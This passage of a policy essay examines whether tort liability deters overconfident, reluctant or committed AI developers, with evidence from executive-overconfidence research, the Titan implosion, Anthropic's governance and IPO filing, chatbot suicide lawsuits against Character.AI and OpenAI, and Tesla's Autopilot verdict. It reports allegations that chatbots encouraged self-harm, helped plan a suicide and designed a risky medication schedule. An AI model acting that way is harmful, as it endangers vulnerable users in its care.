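The interviewed leaders who had been through a disaster may have exaggerated how unprepared they were before it or how much they changed afterwards. More attention after a disaster is also not always an improvement. Earnhart and Friesen point out that people buy more insurance after natural disasters even when the risk has not changed. Still, the pattern in the interviews is consistent with the experiments. It suggests that liability may deter poorly, because deterrence depends on what managers expect before the first catastrophe. Partly for this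 reason, Trout expects insurers to improve most on companies' own judgement when the risks are catastrophic.

### Overconfident executives

People often make the mistake of ignoring rare events, and some executives also seem unusually optimistic about their own companies. Researchers can rarely give chief executives a psychological test, so they look at what executives do with their own money.

The best-known method for identifying overconfident chief executives comes from Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate's *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*. Chief executives often receive options, which let them buy shares in the company at a fixed price. Their salary and reputation already depend on the company, so once the share price has risen well above the fixed price, a prudent executive would usually use some of the options, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier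 and Tate classified executives as overconfident if they repeatedly kept options that were very profitable. On average, these executives did not earn more by waiting, which suggests that they were not acting on good inside information.

The method may not show how executives judge safety risks. It identifies people who think their company's shares will rise, and someone can be too optimistic about sales but still judge the chance of an explosion accurately. An executive might also keep options because he enjoys risk rather than because he underestimates it.

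Ben-David, Graham and Harvey's *Managerial Miscalibration* provides a more direct measure. Over about a decade, they asked American finance chiefs for a range that they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return. In more than 13,000 forecasts, the actual return fell within the range only 36% of the time. The finance chiefs were experienced, worked in the field they were predicting and got regular feedback, yet they were far too sure of their estimates. This doesn't show that they were too optimistic, because someone who is too certain might also exaggerate a danger.

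*Executive Overconfidence and Securities Class Actions*, by Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner, Nanda and Tham, found that companies with overconfident chief executives were more likely to be sued by shareholders who said the company had misled them. Overconfidence among other senior executives had a similar effect. The threat of these lawsuits evidently did not make overconfident executives behave like their peers, even though the evidence of deterrence is clearest for shareholder suits.

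The threat of lawsuits may still have restrained optimistic executives, who might have been sued even more without it. Shareholders also sue when a share price collapses, and an optimist's company may disappoint investors more often even if the executive is no more careless with the truth than others.

Schrand and Zechman's *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting* suggests how honest optimism can lead to a lawsuit. In about three quarters of the 49 enforcement cases they examined, the first misstatement looked like excessive optimism rather than deliberate fraud. When the expected results did not arrive, managers had to admit the error or hide it with a larger misstatement. An overconfident executive who sincerely misjudges a risk can therefore end up concealing what he knows. A developer that told the public its model was safe could face the same choice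 after a bad test result.

*Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance*, by Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, found that board reforms did change these executives' behaviour. In the early 2000s, American reforms required listed companies to have more independent boards. Afterwards, overconfident chief executives invested less and took fewer risks, and their companies performed better. Companies that already met the board requirements did not show the same change, so a general shift in the economy is an unlikely explanation. An independent director can question an optimistic forecast before the company acts on it, whereas a lawsuit usually comes afterwards.

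There is much less evidence on physical harm. Zhang and co-authors' *CEO Hubris and Firm Pollution* found that Chinese companies with more hubristic chief executives polluted more. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak's *Throwing Caution to the Wind* found more product recalls at companies that paid their chief executives more heavily in stock options. That result, like the link between executives' pay and pollution after *Bestfoods*, concerns incentives more than beliefs. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, because a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would keep selling.

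### The loss of the Titan

In the cases so far, executives' mistakes mostly harmed other people. Stockton Rush, chief executive of the American company OceanGate, also put his own life at risk. In June 2023 he piloted the company's submersible, the Titan, towards the wreck of the Titanic with four other people on board. The submersible's carbon-fibre hull imploded, killing all five.

The US Coast Guard concluded in an August 2025 report that the Titan disaster was preventable. It blamed OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection of the vessel, and a workplace culture that discouraged employees from raising concerns. The company had fired its director of marine operations in 2018 after he warned about the hull, and no independent body had certified the vessel. The Coast Guard also found that OceanGate had avoided regulatory scrutiny for years, partly by presenting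 its voyages as scientific work.

The Titan had reached the Titanic several times before, so Rush could point to a record of success. But in July 2022, people on board heard a loud bang as the vessel surfaced. OceanGate had fitted sensors to warn of damage to the hull, and their readings changed after the bang. The company did not investigate properly and kept using the vessel. Lack of experience was therefore only part of the problem, because Rush had a system designed to detect this danger and did not act on its readings.

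If Rush had believed that the hull was likely to fail, fear for his own life should have stopped him long before fear of a lawsuit would have. Larger damages therefore seem unlikely to have changed his mind. The case shows that an executive can take a risk even when an accident could kill him.

The Titan case does not show how common such executives are. People know about Rush because the submersible imploded, but nobody keeps a list of equally confident executives who heeded a warning and cancelled a dive. Rush may have underestimated the danger, or he may have understood it fairly well and accepted it because he badly wanted to succeed. OceanGate was also short of money, and stopping to build a new hull would have been expensive. Overconfidence, commitment and financial pressure could each explain his decision, but they require different remedies.

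### Few studies observe both belief and behaviour

A proper test of the theory would require knowing what managers believed about a risk, what liability they expected and what they then did about safety. The closest studies each lack some of this information.

| Study | What it recorded about belief | What it recorded about behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Thornton and colleagues | Managers' estimates of detection and fines | Managers' own reports of past changes |
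| Braithwaite and Makkai | Managers' estimates of detection and sanctions | Inspectors' scores for each nursing home |
| Earnhart and Friesen | Nothing, because the scenarios supplied the odds | What managers said they would do |
| Carrier and colleagues | Doctors' worry about malpractice | Tests and other services billed for patients |
| Banerjee and co-authors, on lawsuits | Optimism inferred from stock options | Whether shareholders sued |

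Only the study of doctors records both beliefs about liability for physical injury and what people did, and it measured how worried the doctors were rather than how likely they thought liability was. The nursing-home study has the best measures of both belief and behaviour, but a regulator imposed the penalties and the managers expected to be caught.

Researchers have measured ignorance of penalties, neglect of rare events and overconfidence among executives fairly well. From these findings and the model of care, it is reasonable to infer that a company with these failings discounts its liability and so spends too little on preventing a catastrophe, but the size of the effect is unknown. Belief and behaviour were only weakly linked in the studies of fines, so correcting a company's estimate of its liability might change its conduct less than the model predicts.

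## Overconfident and committed AI developers

An optimistic AI developer might release a dangerous model because its leaders think the danger is small. A reluctant developer's leaders think the danger is large, but expect a less careful rival to build the same technology if they hold back. A committed developer's leaders value the result above money and accept a real chance of ruin to get it. A single company can be a mixture, because its leaders may disagree or hold several of these views at once. The distinction still matters because the threat of damages affects each type differently.

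### Optimistic developers and the winner's curse

When oil companies bid for a field without knowing how much oil it holds, the company with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate is usually too high. Economists call this the winner's curse. Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law could have a similar effect on AI developers. How strongly the threat of damages deters a company depends on how risky the company thinks its models are, so the companies that release models most eagerly will be the ones that judge their models safest, "however irrationally".

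Suppose a developer would gain $10 billion from releasing a model, and nobody else would gain anything. A catastrophe would do $200 billion of damage, and the developer would certainly have to pay for all of it and could afford to. It will therefore release the model if it puts the risk below 5%. The true risk is 10%, so a release would do $20 billion of harm on average and should not go ahead.

Now suppose several developers face this choice and estimate the risk independently. Their estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, but about one developer in six puts the risk at half its true level or less. (The calculation assumes that the estimates form a bell curve on a scale where each step doubles the risk.)

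| Number of developers | Chance that at least one releases the model | Typical lowest estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 10% |
| 5 | 58% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 82% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 97% | 2.8% |

With one developer, liability prevents the release five times out of six. With ten, it usually fails, although the developers are no more biased than before. The most optimistic of the ten typically counts about 35% of the true risk. In the earlier negligence example, a company that counted less than 37% of the harm found it cheaper to ignore the legal standard, so this developer would too, even though it expected to pay in full.

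Courts could offset the effect by raising damages. They would have to charge about $430 billion, more than twice the harm, to bring the chance that any of the ten developers releases its model back down to 16%. That would also stop developers who estimate risk accurately from releasing models with a true risk of 3% or 4%, which are worth releasing in this example.

In 2016, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem they called the unilateralist's curse, which arises even among people who only want to do good. When each person can take a step alone and judges independently whether it would be harmful, the chance that someone wrongly goes ahead rises with the number of people. They argued for a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be slower to act when others who could have acted chose not to.

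Trout applies the idea to an idealistic start-up founder who doesn't mind losing money. The founder believes he has made a superhuman AI safe, ignores the few outsiders who know enough to warn him, and releases it to benefit everyone. The prospect of damages would hardly influence him, because he is sure he will never owe any.

Trout also suspects that AI start-ups are especially prone to the winner's curse. Their founders tend to be optimists, venture capital rewards big gambles, and young companies have had few chances to find out that their estimates were wrong.

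The table probably overstates the problem in one respect, because real developers do not judge the risk independently. They read the same research, run similar tests and hire each other's staff. If all ten developers shared one estimate, the chance of a release would stay at 16%, but all ten would make the same mistake when that estimate was too low.

A developer that knows about the curse can also correct for it. Before releasing a model that nine rivals had held back, it could ask what they had seen. If the ten developers in the example pooled their estimates and acted on the average, the chance of a wrong release would fall below 0.1%. But competitors are reluctant to share what they know, and Trout adds that competition law makes it harder for them to agree on anything. He thinks the industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, has a very long way to go before its members could police each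 other.

### Reluctant developers

Suppose a developer thinks that releasing its model carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is an 80% chance that a rival will release a similar model with a 20% risk, so holding back carries a 16% risk. If the developer also thinks that going first would keep the rival out, it will conclude that releasing the model lowers the risk by 6 percentage points. If the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, that reduction is worth $60 billion on average.

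A developer that caused a catastrophe could hardly escape liability by arguing that someone else would probably have caused a worse one. If it could pay in full, its expected liability would be $100 billion, which might lead it to hold back even though it estimates that holding back is more dangerous. If it were worth only $500 billion, its expected loss would be at most $50 billion. A developer that cared about other people's losses as much as its own would then go ahead even if it expected no profit.

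This reasoning depends on judgements that a developer is badly placed to make. In the example, a release lowers the risk only if the chance that the rival would go ahead is above 50%. A developer that wants to go ahead anyway has a motive to think its rivals are reckless, and they may think the same about it. If two developers each release a model for this reason, and each model carries a 10% risk, the combined risk is about 19%, compared with zero if both had held back.

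A release can also push rivals to hurry, and tort law doesn't cover that effect. Weil gives an example in which Meta publishes a model's weights and Chinese developers learn from them. OpenAI then comes under pressure to move faster, takes less care and releases a system that causes harm. Weil thinks it is "just not plausible" that a court would make Meta pay for that harm.

Liability could still influence a reluctant developer indirectly, by deterring its rival. If the threat of damages brought the rival's chance of going ahead below 50%, the developer in the example would lose its reason to release the model. That works only if the rival takes liability seriously, and it may not if it is an optimist or is in a country where American victims cannot enforce a judgment. Weil concedes that tort law alone does not solve the international problem. He suggests a treaty under which the United States,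 China and other countries would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that it is feasible.

### Committed developers and the ceiling on liability

A company cannot lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $500 billion and sees a 10% chance of catastrophe, its expected liability is at most $50 billion, whether the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage or kill everyone. It will go ahead if it values the release at more than $50 billion. Weil points out that after a bad enough disaster there might be no working courts, and the company would then pay nothing.

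The ceiling, as a share of the company's value, equals the chance of catastrophe the company perceives. For a developer worth $500 billion, the ceiling is $125 billion if it sees a 25% chance and $5 billion if it sees a 1% chance.

Under a negligence rule, the developer has a financial incentive of up to $50 billion to take whatever precautions a court would require. But like any company that meets the standard, it then has no financial reason to hold back a release that is still too dangerous.

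Even a company that cares only about money might decide that the ceiling is low enough to ignore. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that Anthropic was valued at $965 billion after a funding round in May 2026, up from $183 billion in September 2025. At that value, a 10% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $96.5 billion. The valuation rose by about eight times that amount over those months, though $65 billion of the increase was the new investment itself. A developer that expected similar growth from its next model might accept a 10% chance of ruin for purely commercial reasons.

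A committed developer may still pay for inexpensive precautions, because bankruptcy would end its mission. Lowering the risk of catastrophe from a release from 10% to 9% would save the $500 billion company $5 billion on average. If the developer also valued the chance to continue its work at $500 billion, in addition to its market value, the same precaution would be worth $10 billion to it. Commitment therefore makes the developer willing to spend more on precautions, but also more willing to go ahead with the release. If the catastrophe would do $5 trillion of damage, the precaution is worth $50 billion to society, so the developer would still spend too little.

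Suppose instead that the same reduction in risk required six more months of testing, and the developer thought the delay would raise its chance of losing to a rival by 5 percentage points. If it would then lose everything it valued, $1 trillion in this example, the delay would cost it $50 billion on average, five times what the testing was worth to it. So liability may persuade a committed developer to hire more security staff and monitor its models, but not to accept a long delay for testing.

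How much a developer fears bankruptcy also depends on what it is committed to. A developer that wants to build advanced AI itself would lose the chance to do so if it went bankrupt. Bankruptcy matters less to a developer that only wants the technology to exist, because another company could hire its researchers or buy its models.

Some consequences of an accident could worry a committed developer more than paying damages. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the American public and regulators turned against nuclear power, and expansion slowed. Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years after the Fukushima disaster in 2011. Trout expects a comparable AI accident to hurt every developer, including those that had nothing to do with it. This prospect should frighten developers that care mainly about their mission as well as those that care about profit.

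A developer's own leaders would be among the victims of a catastrophe that might kill everyone. If they take that danger seriously, the threat of damages adds little to their existing reasons to avoid it. If they don't, they will not expect to pay damages either.

### What developers say about the danger

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he considered the risk from current models low but worried about a future superintelligence.

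Leaders of other AI companies have acknowledged the danger without giving a number. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Amodei in signing a one-sentence statement organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. It said the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war.

AI developers who publicly warn of catastrophe may still think that a particular model they release is very unlikely to cause one. Amodei's estimate covers AI in general, including systems that other companies may build, so multiplying it by Anthropic's value would not give Anthropic's expected liability. The expected liability from a release depends on the chance that this specific model causes a catastrophe. If a $500 billion company put that chance at 0.5%, it would expect to lose at most $2.5 billion.

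A leader can also be pessimistic about AI in general but too confident in his own company's safeguards. Franzoni would call such a developer precaution-optimistic. In the earlier example, this error undermined a negligence standard faster than underestimating the danger did. Published estimates of extinction risk cannot show this overconfidence, because they do not separate the danger of the technology from the quality of one company's safeguards.

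Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public is a better guide to what the company expects from an accident. Nolan quotes a warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern that Anthropic acknowledges exists "within our organization". The company also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that the company listed liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust among the consequences.

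Anthropic is evidently aware of its legal exposure, but it is harder to tell how much weight its leaders give it. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the company's 335-page filing, though companies have to disclose their risks when they sell shares, and leaving one out can lead to a lawsuit. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems with controlling the company's models as routine, because Anthropic wants to look like a normal company.

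### Racing and pausing

Anthropic's public position on slowing down resembles that of a reluctant developer. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its peers worldwide agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Mowshowitz interprets the October filing similarly, as meaning that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but wants other measures to slow development to apply to the whole industry. He also takes it to mean that the company plans to use AI to build better AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

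Critics think this amounts to racing. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that his warning and Hubinger's estimate drew wide attention that week, while lawyers for both companies were preparing public share offerings. Anthropic responded by pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development or strengthen its safeguards.

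In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reports that by the end of November, however, the company had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI. The delay counts against the claim that Anthropic will never slow down unless its rivals do. But it is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a long pause, because a short delay hurts the company much less than falling a generation behind.

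A company that sincerely feared a careless rival would behave roughly this way, but so would one that mainly wanted to keep its place in the market and found its rivals a convenient excuse. Bloomberg Law mentions a third explanation, that Anthropic's warnings are "doom marketing" meant to advertise how powerful its products are. Public statements are not enough to tell which explanation is right. If governments required every developer to slow down, the developers' responses would be better evidence, because a reluctant developer should welcome the rule and comply without looking for ways around it.

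Which motive is the real one matters less for the study of liability. US tort law applied to Anthropic throughout this period, yet in February the company still dropped its promise to pause even if other developers did not. Expected damages may have made it more careful in other ways, but they did not outweigh its reasons for dropping that promise.

### Who can overrule the founders

Liability costs a company's owners money, so they have a reason to replace managers who are careless about liability. At Anthropic, outside shareholders will have little power to do this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. A company formed by the seven co-founders will hold it. The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board.

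Anthropic's founders can outvote all other shareholders combined on most questions, and shareholders do not elect most of the directors. The company warns that shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

The trust's members are meant to have no financial interest in the company, so they would lose no money if an accident wiped out the value of its shares. They might still want to prevent an accident, because their job is to help the company balance profit against its public purpose, but expected damages would influence them less directly than they influence an ordinary investor. The directors do have to consider shareholders' financial interests. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the law requires it to balance those interests against the interests of the people it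 affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

Founder control could make the company safer or more dangerous. It prevents investors who want rapid growth from forcing out a chief executive who holds back a profitable model, but it also prevents investors from removing one who releases a model too early. The company's response to liability will therefore depend unusually heavily on the founders' beliefs, which is a problem if they are too optimistic about their safeguards.

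The trust might correct such a mistake, just as the independent boards that Banerjee and co-authors studied restrained overconfident chief executives. But Mowshowitz thinks the trust seems well suited to general governance and not to AI safety, and that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

The founders control the company, but they still depend on investors to some extent. By Mowshowitz's figures, the company has $131 billion in cash but has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, so it will need enormous revenue or new investment. If investors thought a large judgment was likely, they could refuse to buy shares or demand a lower price, which would put pressure on the founders without a shareholder vote.

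### Companies with much to lose

Describing developers as idealists or gamblers may be misleading. Frontier AI companies sell products, compete for customers and have large legal departments. On this view, they should respond to expected liability much as oil or drug companies do, whatever their leaders believe about superintelligence.

What Anthropic told investors gives some support for this. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so it has already had to bear a large legal cost itself. It is also paying more to insure its directors and executives against lawsuits, and a finance department notices both costs.

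Sellers also mentions Anthropic's uncapped promises to compensate customers. A company that was very worried about liability would normally try to cap them. Anthropic may consider the covered losses unlikely, or it may have had to offer the promises to win customers. Either way, its commercial interests do not always lead it to reduce its legal exposure.

The argument works best for accidents that a developer could pay for. Suppose a company with $131 billion in cash faces a 1% chance of an accident that would cost it $20 billion. Halving the risk would save it $100 million on average, so it should be willing to spend $50 million to do that. A committed developer should make that investment because an accident would use up money it needs for researchers and computing power. A reluctant developer should too, since an expensive accident would help the rival it fears. An optimistic developer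 might not, if it thought the risk was already negligible.

A developer's desire to make money helps much less when a catastrophe would bankrupt the company. Even a company that cares only about profit can lose no more than it owns, which caps its expected liability, and a valuable enough product can make the gamble worthwhile. Lawyers can warn that a disaster would destroy the company, but they cannot raise that cap. Weil would address both the cap and irrational developers by requiring insurance that scales with how dangerous a model could be, so that an insurer more cautious than the developer also has to judge the risk before the model's release.

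## What AI companies have done when sued or threatened with liability

Since October 2024, many families, users and state attorneys general have sued AI companies over harm they blame on chatbots, and the companies have often changed their products soon afterwards. These cases are the most direct evidence of how AI developers respond to liability. But it is hard to tell whether the lawsuits caused the changes, because a death that leads to a lawsuit usually also leads to press coverage and demands for regulation.

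In *ai chatbot lawsuits*, Moen (2026) reviewed the court records and found that by late October 2026 no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. The companies therefore made their changes without waiting for a judgment. The economic theory predicts this, but a company worried only about its reputation might have done the same.

### Character.AI

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google on October 22, 2024. Character Technologies runs the companion chatbot app Character.AI. Garcia alleged that her 14-year-old son died by suicide because of his long and intimate conversations with the app's chatbots.

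Within a day, the company announced new guardrails for minors and a pop-up that would direct users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. Two Texas parents sued on December 9, and three days later the company announced a separate model for teenagers. Three days is too short to build a new model, so the Texas suit cannot have prompted that work, though Garcia's might have.

In May 2025 the judge in *Garcia* let most of the claims go ahead. She ruled that the app is a product for claims about defects in the app, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. On October 29, 2025, five months later, Character.AI announced its largest change, a ban on open-ended conversations between under-18s and its chatbots. The ban took full effect on November 25, 13 months after Garcia sued.

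By then the company faced several kinds of pressure. More families had sued in September. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how their chatbots affect children. California had passed a law on companion chatbots that gave injured users a right to sue. The day before the announcement, two US senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors. The company itself mentioned news reports and questions from regulators, but not lawsuits.

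The earlier safeguards may not have worked well. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes a suit in which Kentucky's attorney general cites disturbing conversations from 2025, after the first round of changes. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour in October 2026. This is mildly encouraging, although one journalist's test would miss a rare failure.

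Garcia and Character Technologies agreed to settle in January 2026, and she formally dropped the case on October 15, three days after the company filed for bankruptcy. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports more than $50 million in debt, which the company blamed on high development costs. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that also lists "potential litigation related liabilities", so the lawsuits were probably one cause among several.

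Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how quickly a start-up can become judgment-proof (unable to pay damages). *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in a 2024 deal that took away the founders and dozens of employees. Garcia sued a few weeks later. Two years after the deal, the largest sum on offer was $20 million from Disney, for what CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* describes as a licence to the company's intellectual property. The families who had already sued could also pursue Google, which joined the settlement. Someone harmed by the app later might find it harder to sue a defendant able to pay damages.

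### OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had helped their son plan his suicide that April. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the same day, conceded that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations and promised parental controls. The company had planned to publish more on the subject later, but said that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to do so sooner. Attention to the deaths therefore affected when OpenAI made the announcement, but may not have prompted the work itself, because a week later OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) said that the company had begun developing features for families earlier in the year.

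| Date | What OpenAI did | Days after the Raine suit |
|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | Promised parental controls | 0 |
| September 29, 2025 | Launched parental controls, with alerts to parents | 34 |
| October 27, 2025 | Announced a model update for users in distress | 62 |
| January 20, 2026 | Began estimating which users are under 18 | 147 |
| February 13, 2026 | Removed the GPT-4o model from ChatGPT | 171 |
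| May 7, 2026 | Let adults name a contact to alert if they seem at risk | 254 |
| August 18, 2026 | Launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers | 357 |

These changes overlap with what the family wanted, but they are weaker. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the Raines called for mandatory age verification, parental consent for minors, and an automatic end to any conversation about methods of self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says the controls work only if a teenager agrees to link accounts. The teenager can also unlink the account, though the parent then gets a message.

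OpenAI did not require proof of age either. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a system that estimates age from signals such as the times of day when someone uses ChatGPT, and applies the stricter settings when the estimate is uncertain. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests and point the user to help. That could be safer than ending the conversation, since cutting off someone in crisis is also dangerous.

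The available measurements suggest ChatGPT improved. GPT-5, which OpenAI released a few weeks before the Raine suit, gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the October update cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. Progress may have sped up after the suit, but the two figures may not be comparable. OpenAI also chose the tests and set the standard for a good answer, and neither figure measures how many people avoided harm.

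Most of the early changes protected minors, but several later plaintiffs sued over harm to adults. Zane Shamblin's parents sued on November 6, 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. He died at 23, so parental controls could not have helped him. OpenAI had said in August that it was exploring alerts for adults' chosen contacts, so the suit may not have prompted the alerts it launched six months after the filing. The October model update also came ten days before the suit.

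GPT-4o was at the centre of these cases, so its removal is perhaps the best test of what OpenAI would give up. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT in early August 2025, but brought it back within days for paying customers after they complained. It kept the model for nearly six months after the Raines sued. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, which announced the final withdrawal, reports that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day and that outside developers could still use it. Customer demand seems to have mattered more to the timing than the lawsuits did.

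The courts have moved slowly. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 cases, including *Raine*, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By August the court had got as far as approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Plaintiffs are still filing new suits: Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that in late October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing her medication.

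### Pressure from outside the courtroom

On August 25, 2025, the day before the Raines sued, 44 attorneys general warned OpenAI and other AI companies that they would hold them responsible for harm to children. The FTC's September order covered OpenAI too. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death* (2025) notes that the suit followed a series of other reports about heavy chatbot users.

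The attorneys general of California and Delaware had particular influence over OpenAI because they could have blocked its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. OpenAI had good reason to please them even if it thought it would win every lawsuit. It says that it worked with them, among others, on its parental controls while it was pursuing the plan. They let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025, a month after the controls appeared.

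Meta, which the Raines did not sue, offers a rough comparison. Within days of their suit, it also announced that its chatbots would stop discussing suicide and self-harm with teenagers. Meta was facing its own scandal over how its chatbots talked to children. This suggests that publicity and political pressure can produce changes like OpenAI's without a similar lawsuit, although Meta may also have feared that it would be sued next.

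OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it would keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". It has a legal reason to describe its work that way, because in California a plaintiff who claims a product was defective can sometimes use a later safety improvement as evidence against the maker.

The lawsuits probably influenced when the companies acted and which users they protected first, but it is much less clear that they caused changes that would not have happened anyway. Journalists and officials can also use the detailed allegations in a family's complaint, so some of the outside pressure may itself result from litigation.

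State governments have since sued OpenAI too, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more states on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the October suits mainly accuse the company of presenting its products as safe when they were not. The states cite, for example, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. A company can reduce its exposure to such claims by making its products safer, but also by promising less. If these suits lead developers to see public safety commitments as a legal risk, they could become less willing to make them.

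### Tesla after the Benavides verdict

A jury did reach a verdict in a case about Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. In 2019 a driver in Florida was using Autopilot when he reached for a phone he had dropped. His car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one third responsible. Tesla owed about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

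Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. If it cared only about the money in this case and expected that losing would bring an award as large as the actual one, it must have put its chance of losing below about 25%. Tesla had won earlier trials over Autopilot, so that estimate was not obviously foolish. The refusal is rare evidence of how a company estimated its own liability, and the estimate turned out to be too low.

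In August 2025, a jury punished Tesla over a crash in which the driver was distracted by his phone. Tesla soon settled lawsuits over other crashes, so the verdict seems to have changed how it dealt with plaintiffs. The effect on its cars is harder to see. In December 2025, Elon Musk, its chief executive, said that a new version of the more advanced Full Self-Driving software would let drivers text in some traffic conditions. Tesla may believe that the newer software is safe enough for this, but a simple theory of deterrence predicts that the company would become stricter about phone use after the verdict.

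The clearest changes to Tesla's driver-assistance products followed action by regulators. In December 2023, after a long federal investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. In December 2025, California's motor vehicle department found that the name Autopilot misled customers and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state. By February 2026 Tesla had stopped using the name in its marketing there, and the department dropped the threat. In January, Tesla had also stopped including Autopilot with new cars, but it had a commercial motive for doing so, because buyers who wanted similar features would have to subscribe to Full Self-Driving.

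The verdict may have given the regulators more leverage, and design changes can take years to appear in cars on the road. But $243 million is about 0.25% of Tesla's 2024 revenue, and losing the right to sell cars in California for even a month would probably have worried the company more.

### Lobbying over liability

Companies can also respond to the threat of liability by trying to change the law. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused or imminently threatened serious harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Meta objected to holding developers responsible for what other people do with their models. Musk, who owns xAI, supported the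 bill.

Anthropic asked legislators to drop most of the bill's enforcement before any harm occurred and instead hold developers responsible after a catastrophe. After they accepted many of its changes, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company may prefer liability to inspections because it sincerely thinks liability leaves more room for better safety methods. But a developer that is confident in its safeguards would also prefer liability, because it expects never to pay damages, so the preference alone doesn't show whether a company is careful or overconfident.

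Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, saying that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for something risky. A year later, California passed a different law, SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, called SB 1047 "more of a liability-focused bill". Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people. That limit applies to the state's penalties and does not prevent victims from suing.

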